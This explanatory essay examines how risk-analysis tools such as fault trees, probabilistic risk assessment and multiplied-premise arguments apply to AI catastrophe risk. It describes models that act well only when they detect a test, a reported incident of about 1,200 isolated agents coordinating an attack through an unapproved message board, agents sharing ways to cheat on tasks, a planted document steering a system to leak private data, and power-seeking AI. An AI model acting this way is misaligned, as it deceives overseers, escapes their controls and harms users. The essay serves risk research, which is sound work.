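# What standard risk analysis contributes to AI catastrophe assessment, and where it distorts it

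## Risk, probability and three features of AI risk

Risk analysis is the study of how accidents and attacks could happen, how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Its numerical methods come largely from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, where engineers had to judge a design's safety without waiting for many accidents to happen. One standard tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which models the sequences of events that lead to accidents to estimate their likelihood and harm. Where data are scarce, panels of experts supply the numbers. Other tools include expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, and the risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into a rating.

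Since about 2021, researchers have applied these tools to catastrophes that AI might cause. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as an epidemic started with a weapon that an AI system helped design, though each study sets its own threshold. Existential catastrophes are those that cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these laws leave the method largely undefined. The code of practice under the EU act asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are.

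### Three questions

Much quantitative work on risk rests on a definition from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? For each scenario the analyst writes down a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

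R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Without the probabilities, the list contains only hazards, or sources of danger. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten the definition to "probability times consequence", as people often do. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, but a government would prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick instead proposed a curve that shows the chance of ten or more deaths, of a thousand or more, and so on. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and, at each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. Analysts are seldom sure of the curve itself, so the fuller version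 of the definition uses a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The approach remains in use. Paté-Cornell (2025), writing for the Hoover Institution, also describes a quantified risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes, and contrasts this with qualitative assessments, which produce adjectives such as "small".

Nobody can list everything that might happen. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 analysis of accidents at nuclear plants, worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so their existence cannot by itself decide whether to build them. They added that the analyst can create a category called "other" and give it a probability, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

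The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the unlisted part may be much larger for a new technology than for a familiar one. The strength of the second depends on how much experience there is. Suppose that some unforeseen kind of accident strikes at random, once in ten years on average. The probability of three years without one is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, so three quiet years are very weak evidence against that rate. The probability of thirty quiet years is about 5%, so they would be strong evidence against it. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records, whereas general-purpose AI systems have been in wide use for only a few years. Even for reactors the problem never went away, and in a later conference talk Garrick named incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

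### Frequency, belief and two kinds of uncertainty

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. In 10,000 tosses of a coin, the share of heads is a frequency. A person's estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss expresses a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "probability" for degree of belief. To give it a fixed meaning for events that happen once or never, they compared it with drawing from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this scale, a person who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a number no higher than 50 while blindfolded. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the complaint that data can be too scarce to use probability, because they argued that there is nothing else to use when data are scarce.

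The same coin illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before a toss, then tossing the coin, covering it and asking again. Before the toss the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning it comes from chance variation. Once the coin has landed the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning the result is fixed but people don't know it. Most people say 50–50 both times, though grudgingly the second time, so the number alone isn't enough to tell which kind of uncertainty it describes. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him.

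Engineers separate epistemic uncertainty from chance variation because more data can reduce only the first. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.27%. This figure treats the averages as known, but in practice engineers estimate them from limited data. If the average strength is 45, a tenth lower, the same formula gives a failure probability of about 1%, nearly four times as high.

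Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends partly on the modeller. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) take a pragmatic approach and call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that test, uncertainty about whether a given AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is epistemic, since a good enough experiment could settle it. Uncertainty about which of many would-be attackers gets lucky in the laboratory is closer to aleatory.

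### From risk to deep uncertainty

Some uncertainties are also harder to put into numbers than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He thought measurement needs a group of similar cases. People can calculate the odds for a perfect die, but an insurer needs statistics on fires. Although nobody can tell whether a particular building will burn, the proportion across many buildings is steady enough to set a premium. Knight borrows another example from the economist von Mangoldt: a champagne maker can treat bursting bottles as a production cost because a nearly constant share of them burst. When a situation is too nearly unique to belong to any such group, people must rely on judgement. Knight thought they could still name odds. He wrote that for a single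 decision taken on its own, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act.

Forty years later, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg disputed that last point with a thought experiment in which many people prefer a bet at known odds to the same bet at unknown odds. He used "ambiguity" for a quality of the information behind an estimate, which depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and unanimity. Ambiguity is high when evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. The term now commonly describes situations in which the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Two of Ellsberg's examples, the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, fit AI fairly well, though he was not writing about AI.

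Deep uncertainty is more severe than ambiguity because even the possible outcomes and how they come about can be in dispute. The DMDU Society, an association for the study of decision making under deep uncertainty, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities to feed into it, or which consequences count and by how much. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the US research institute where some of the core methods originated, gives nearly the same list. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) adds doubt about which actions will be available.

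One AI system can raise questions all along this scale. A filter blocks some share of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and a tester can measure that frequency by repeated trials. The chance that some group gets past the filter next year is ambiguous. It is deeply uncertain whether far more capable systems would resist human control, and how to weigh that possibility against their benefits, because experts disagree about the mechanism as well as the odds.

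Kaplan and Garrick would still ask for a probability in every one of these cases. They held that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probability. That seems right only if the two also share a model for interpreting the evidence, and deep uncertainty means that they do not. A number can still be useful there, because someone who estimates 50% can at least challenge someone who estimates 5%, but neither estimate is as well supported as the figures in a fire insurer's table.

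### Three features of AI risk

AI catastrophes are hard to assess with standard risk tools for three reasons, and the clearest is that there are few or no past events to count. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses an example from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI system helps someone make and use a biological weapon, and notes that even describing the case raises basic questions about what such a weapon would look like and how an attacker might deploy it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had no rate of past attacks to work from.

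Risk is also harder to assess when adversaries can react. A pipe corrodes at the same rate whether or not its owner publishes the inspection report, but an attacker can read a published security assessment and try something else. Cyberattacks are the plainest AI example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that reports of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks became more frequent and more detailed between January 2025 and early 2026. Some of that increase may reflect closer monitoring, since more developers now publish what they see, but attackers can also read those publications and change their methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the established tools for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

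The AI system may react as well. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that testers face an adaptive opponent and that the system under test may show "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a low failure rate in testing is poor evidence that it will rarely fail in ordinary use.

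Finally, capabilities change while the assessment is under way. In the year or so after the first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, several AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time. An analyst who began a year-long study of the models available that January would have finished it after considerably stronger ones had appeared. In Knight's account of insurance, statistics from past cases are useful to the extent that the next case resembles them, and insurers put constant effort into sorting buildings into similar groups. A failure rate measured on one generation of models may describe the next generation badly, and nobody can be sure in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

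### Finding hazards, estimating their size, guiding a choice

A method of risk analysis can find hazards, estimate their size, or guide a choice. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of potential and observed harms from AI, helps with finding hazards, but a long catalogue with overlapping entries does not show which hazards deserve the most money or attention. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework from computer security, is better at estimating the size of a risk than at finding hazards. It breaks a cyber risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, then combines estimates of each into an overall figure. Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk, but find that security frameworks of this kind lack the causal structure to trace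 how a particular AI capability would open a new path of attack.

In their judgement, research on AI catastrophe has become good at developing scenarios but remains poor at assigning probabilities to them. Without some sense of the relative size of the risks, it is hard to rank safeguards or decide where to set a limit.

Better estimates would not settle those decisions either. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of an option that also has costs and benefits. A 1% chance of disaster may be worth accepting if every alternative is worse, but not if a cheap precaution would halve it. Someone also has to draw up the options and decide which contingencies matter before applying any decision rule. Helgeson calls this structuring the decision, and finds that decision theorists have given much less guidance on it than on the choice that follows. Structuring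 can sometimes make up for a poor estimate of a risk's size. Robust decision making, for example, looks for policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures, so it can guide a choice between policies before anyone has agreed on how likely those futures are.

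## Probabilistic risk assessment of AI systems

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, if analysts know enough about the smaller events that would combine to cause them. Its two main tools are fault trees and event trees.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. The analyst starts with one unwanted "top event", lists what could directly cause it, does the same for each of those causes, and stops at events simple enough for their probabilities to be estimated. Logic gates connect the levels. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen together.

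Suppose the top event is that an outsider obtains dangerous instructions from an AI model within a year. This happens if a thief steals the model and runs it without safeguards, or if a filter on requests fails and the model also fails to refuse. The filter fails if an engineer switches it off by mistake or if the outsider's wording slips past it. Let the probabilities, which are invented, be 0.0005 for theft, 0.001 for the engineer's mistake, 0.02 for the wording and 0.05 for the failure to refuse. Small probabilities under an OR gate roughly add, so the probability that the filter fails is about 0.021. Independent probabilities under an AND gate multiply, so the probability that the filter and the refusal both fail is 0.021 × 0.05, or about 0.00105. Adding the probability of theft gives about 0.00155 for the top event, or roughly 1 in 650.

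The tree is useful even without the numbers. Engineers look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. Here theft alone is a cut set, while either of the filter's two faults causes the top event only if the model also fails to refuse. Even a perfect filter would leave a risk of 1 in 2,000 from theft. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using cut sets to decide which AI scenarios to quantify first, since nobody has the resources to quantify them all.

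An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks in one in ten of those cases, the worst branch has a frequency of 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year. Each later probability is conditional on the earlier events, because a melting core strains the containment more than an intact one does.

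In practice analysts combine event trees and fault trees. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree for each safety system supplies the probability at its branch. If the inputs are uncertain, analysts can give each one a range of values and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes. For AI, Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree without assigning probabilities to its branches. It begins with the release of a model able to write convincing phishing messages, then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure.

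### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large test of these methods. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American nuclear plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team also found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, at a time when regulators focused on sudden breaks in large pipes. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

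A year later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused part of the core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Touzet and colleagues describe the accident as a turning point for PRA, because traditional analysis had struggled to predict such a mixture of equipment failures and human errors. The earlier study had pointed to this kind of accident, though it had not predicted the specific one at that plant.

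Its estimate of how often reactor cores melt has held up less well. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 rate implies about one melted core. Leaving aside smaller cases of melted fuel, there have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which wrecked the cores of five reactors. If accidents happen at random and the expected number is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, though it is weak evidence about the two plants Rasmussen's team studied. Chernobyl in particular had a very different design.

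In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, which used formal expert panels to study five plants and reported wide ranges of uncertainty. For accidents that start inside the plant, the average estimates of core damage ran from about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 340 in a million at Zion in Illinois. Much of Zion's figure came from one cooling-water system that served both the seals of the main pumps and the emergency pumps, so its loss could start a leak and also disable the response to it. Planned changes at the plant cut the estimate to around 60 in a million. Engineers can use a finding like this to identify what to fix, even if every absolute figure is several times too high or too low.

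In spaceflight, the numbers themselves proved useful. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A PRA done for NASA in 1995 gave about 1 in 130. By the programme's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The probability of two or more losses would have been about 28% if the true risk had been 1 in 130 on every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right. The PRA may have been somewhat optimistic, but the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

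No industry that Touzet and colleagues examined relies on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alone. Nuclear regulators also require plants to pass fixed tests, such as surviving a major pipe break while the most important safety system is out of action, however unlikely that may be. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept PRA as evidence for certification because nobody can verify the results, and requires measurements and tests instead. Naval engineers do use probabilistic methods for new technologies with no test record, such as lithium-ion batteries. AI seems more like these technologies, but AI developers have no equivalent of a submarine's hull tests to fall back on, because they cannot yet explain or guarantee much of what their models do.

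### What the trees need

A fault or event tree gives a trustworthy probability only if analysts can divide the system into parts and study them separately. They also need a nearly complete list of the ways the system can fail, data on how often each failure happens, and knowledge of how the failures depend on one another. Nuclear reactors meet these conditions fairly well, space shuttles less well, and AI systems poorly, though some parts of AI systems meet them better than others.

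A power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers, each with its own failure rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from training, and researchers can explain only some of it. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. This is a serious problem for a fault tree of the model itself, but less of one for safeguards such as filters, access controls and human review, which people design and can test one at a time.

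Listing the possible failures is a harder problem, since a general-purpose system has no fixed set of uses. Jackson and colleagues note that any practical model covers only a small selection of scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help analysts judge which of two safeguards removes more risk in the scenarios studied, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

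Failure data are also scarce, so analysts cannot check a whole risk model against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of it instead, for example by running trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the results with the model's assumptions. Even good data go out of date when attackers are involved. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a phishing attacker whose first hundred attempts fail can learn from them. A success rate that treats attempts as independent will then understate the chance of an eventual breach.

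In 1975, reactor analysts had little experience of melted cores, but they did have records for pumps, valves and pipes, many of them from other industries. AI analysts have fewer such records to borrow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems "nascent" compared with established practice elsewhere.

### Safeguards that fail together

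Dependence between safeguards can change a risk estimate by a factor of a thousand. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. The probability of that shared failure is 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and add less than one in a million, so the total is about 1 in 1,000.

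Engineers call this common-cause failure. The result depends almost entirely on the share of failures that have a common cause:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

A fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely help, because with a 10% share the chance of total failure would still be about 1 in 1,000. Cutting the share to 1% would reduce that chance tenfold. The calculation assumes that the common cause always defeats every safeguard. If a safeguard sometimes survives it, the true figure lies between the two extremes.

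Causes that defeat several safeguards at once are common in real accidents. Each joint in *Challenger*'s booster rockets had a rubber seal and a backup, and cold weather stiffened both. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators.

AI safeguards can fail together. If a company uses copies of one model to answer requests, filter them and monitor the results, a phrase that confuses one copy may well confuse the others. On the attacker's side, Jackson and colleagues observe that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. They find that most current risk models assume independence anyway, and that this is "rarely justified". Part of the reason is the effort needed to estimate how events are related. A risk model with five uncertain quantities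 has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has forty-five. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent these links, but somebody still has to estimate them.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines an incident in which independence failed. AI agents at OpenAI had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had communicated through a shared message board that nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate test environments.

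An example with invented numbers shows how communication between agents can change a risk estimate. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat on its task. If the agents are isolated, one or two will probably succeed, and the chance that most do is negligible. If they can share what they find, one discovery lets all of them cheat, and the chance that at least one agent makes it is about 70%. Sharing makes widespread cheating likely instead of practically impossible, although no individual agent has become more capable.

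The incident is a single case, so it gives no rate for how often isolation fails, but it is evidence against assuming by default that separate test environments are independent. It differs from the cold seals and the flooded generators because the link between the agents came from their own behaviour. An engineer can estimate a generator's exposure to floods from maps and past storms, but it is much less clear how to estimate the chance that more capable agents will find a channel the testers overlooked.

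### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the nonprofit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have tried to adapt the method to these conditions. Their framework, "PRA for AI", keeps the causal chains of traditional PRA but drops the precise probabilities. Assessors use a workbook to go through an AI system piece by piece, write scenarios, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and record their reasons.

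The assessors start from a taxonomy of hazards with four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has on sensitive subjects such as biology. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through internet access. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems that might be harmed. Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, and assessors are expected to add their own.

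For each aspect, assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look separately at harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and argue that ordinary accuracy tests are better at detecting incompetence. Assessors can also consider combinations of aspects, since strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may together allow an attack that none of them would allow alone.

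Next, assessors build causal chains in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, someone plants a misleading document among the files an AI system consults. The system retrieves the document, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider. A forward chain runs from the system's ability to take in outside documents to the loss of privacy. A backward chain starts with that loss and lists what must have come before it. Working backward makes it easier to notice that the leak needs both access to private data and a way to send the data out, so removing either would stop it.

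The estimates use broad bands. There are six levels of severity, with thresholds for deaths, money and other harms. The lowest begins at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest, "globally catastrophic", at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. To place a scenario, assessors can split its probability into parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

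Likelihood bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 3.7%, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If each of the three factors lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range covers three of the framework's bands, so the assessor must still pick one or enter the scenario several times.

The paper also gives everyday events as reference points for the bands, but it puts several in the wrong band. It lists throwing a double six three times in a row under 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the probability is about 1 in 47,000, so an assessor who relied on this example would be off by a factor of more than 40. It lists seven heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128, under 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The scale also has no level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. These mistakes are easy to correct, but the examples are meant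 to help people judge small probabilities, which they do badly without help.

The log of assumptions is probably the most useful part of the framework. For every scenario, assessors record the steps, the evidence and its quality, the main assumptions, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the log would contain that result, the test conditions, and why the result was considered relevant. A good log makes an assessment easier to correct. After METR's report, a developer with such records could have searched them for every estimate that relied on agents being isolated, instead of having to guess which conclusions still held.

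When a team's estimates differ widely, its members compare their reasoning in a process adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. If they still disagree, under the framework they use the highest well-justified estimate. They then use a risk matrix to assign each scenario a risk level, and the final report card shows the highest level in each group of aspects.

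Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest estimate to avoid understating risks. This is reasonable for a first search for danger, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20% chance of choosing a band that is too high, and that discussion does not correct the error. A single assessor will overstate the risk 20% of the time, but a team of five will do so about 67% of the time, since one high estimate is enough. The same model will therefore tend to look more dangerous when a larger team assesses it.

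Reporting only the highest-rated scenario can also understate the total risk. Ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one of them happens, but the report card would show the same level as for a single such scenario. A second output, which counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, preserves some of this information. Nuclear analysts instead aim for realistic estimates and add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences. The framework's risk level is better read as a warning than as an estimate of total risk.

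Its developers acknowledge most of the other limits. They accept that estimates for new kinds of risk are subjective, that two teams may not reproduce each other's results, and that nobody can properly validate predictions about unprecedented events. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the project's website, adds that the workbook's examples may anchor assessors' thinking, that rapid progress in AI may make an assessment out of date, and that the method may miss "unknown unknowns", the hazards nobody has thought of. A taxonomy can reduce this last problem by prompting assessors to check areas they would otherwise skip, but it cannot measure what they still miss.

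It is still unclear whether the framework works in practice. According to *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, another page on the website, the developers released an alpha version of the workbook in November 2024. The paper followed in April 2025 and described the workbook as undergoing initial user testing, with illustrative case studies to come. No completed assessment of a real model seems to have appeared since. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote both papers. A fairer test would be for two separate teams to assess the same model and compare their bands. Wide disagreement would show that the numbers depend mostly on who does the assessing, while agreement would show only that the method is consistent, which has not yet been established.

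### When the analysis itself is wrong

There is a further difficulty with very small estimates, however carefully people produce them. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

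P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the probability is 1 in 100. The possibility that the analysis is sound contributes just under 1 in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, almost all of it from possible error. Refining the analysis until it gives 1 in a billion would only reduce the total to about 10 in a million, so checking it for mistakes is far more useful than adding detail.

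Such errors happen in careful technical work. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of roughly 5 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. More precise arithmetic based on that assumption would not have corrected the estimate.

The argument's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the analysis is flawed, which the analysis itself cannot provide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A physicist could reply that such a disaster would remain extremely unlikely even if a particular safety argument were wrong. If the risk in that case is 1 in a billion, the chance of error adds practically nothing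 to the overall risk.

This reply is harder to make for AI, because there is no long record of safe operation or settled theory to justify assuming a tiny risk if the analysis is flawed. Someone who thinks, before seeing any detailed analysis, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe with a probability of 1% should not drop to one in a million because of a single fault tree. The same reasoning applies to alarming results. If an analysis gives 10%, has a 30% chance of being badly flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the combined figure is 7.3%. Allowing for error in an analysis moves the estimate towards what a person would have believed without the analysis, which may be higher or lower.

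One remedy is to get a second analysis. If each analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both will be flawed only once in a million times. But analyses can have common-cause failures too. If a tenth of the flaws come from a shared mistake, both will be flawed about once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times worse than if the flaws were independent but still ten times better than relying on one analysis. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions largely for this reason. Agreement between two teams is much weaker evidence if they work from the same list of hazards and the same test results, and both believe the agents are isolated.

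## Multiplying probabilities along an argument for catastrophe

Fault trees and event trees start from the parts of a system. Nobody can examine the parts of an AI system that does not exist yet, so people who estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe often divide an argument into premises that together lead to the catastrophe. They give each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities, as engineers do along one branch of an event tree.

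This rule does not require independent premises, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. It also adds no information beyond the probabilities being multiplied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the rule to routes from an AI-caused disaster to an existential one, calls the result "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". Any error comes from the choice of premises or the probabilities people assign to them.

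### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. His argument is about systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. In the table, these systems are labelled "capable planners".

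| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Capable planners become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
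| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But he thought developers might only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control everywhere.

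Carlsmith called these figures unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Small changes to every premise can produce a shift that large. Subtracting ten percentage points from each lowers the result to about 1.6%, and adding ten points to each, capped at 100%, raises it to about 12.7%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

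Some premises matter more than others. Raising the third from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while making the last one certain increases it by only about a twentieth. A reader who now regards the first premise as certain and agrees with Carlsmith about the rest gets about 8%.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is only weak reassurance, because the two estimates are inconsistent. The shorter version drops two requirements, the strong incentives and the first trillion dollars of damage, so it covers every scenario in the longer version and some others. Its probability should be at least as high, but it is 4.55%, compared with 5.14% for the longer version. The gap is tiny, but it shows how easily one person's probabilities can conflict, even when that person is checking them for consistency.

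### Too many stages, or too good a story

Long chains of steps tend to produce small probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the events needed for transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and got 0.4%. This was much lower than its authors' intuition before they began, even though some of their individual probabilities seemed optimistic to them. Such a gap means that either the intuition or the steps are wrong.

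Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, thinks the error usually lies in the steps, and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the later stages in the world he expected, rather than one where Trump had already surprised him four times.

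The adjustment needed can be large. Suppose three premises all depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each premise has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, so the second premise should get 82% given the first, and the third 89% given the first two. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer of about 36%, almost three times as high.

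People also avoid extreme figures. Someone who never goes above 80% cannot give a six-step argument more than 26%, however strong it is.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that a single chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepted this and suggested adding a percentage point or two for it. One route that his premises miss is a gradual loss of human control through changes in institutions, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes could happen without any sudden disaster. A formula can include more than one route by adding them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at:

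p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

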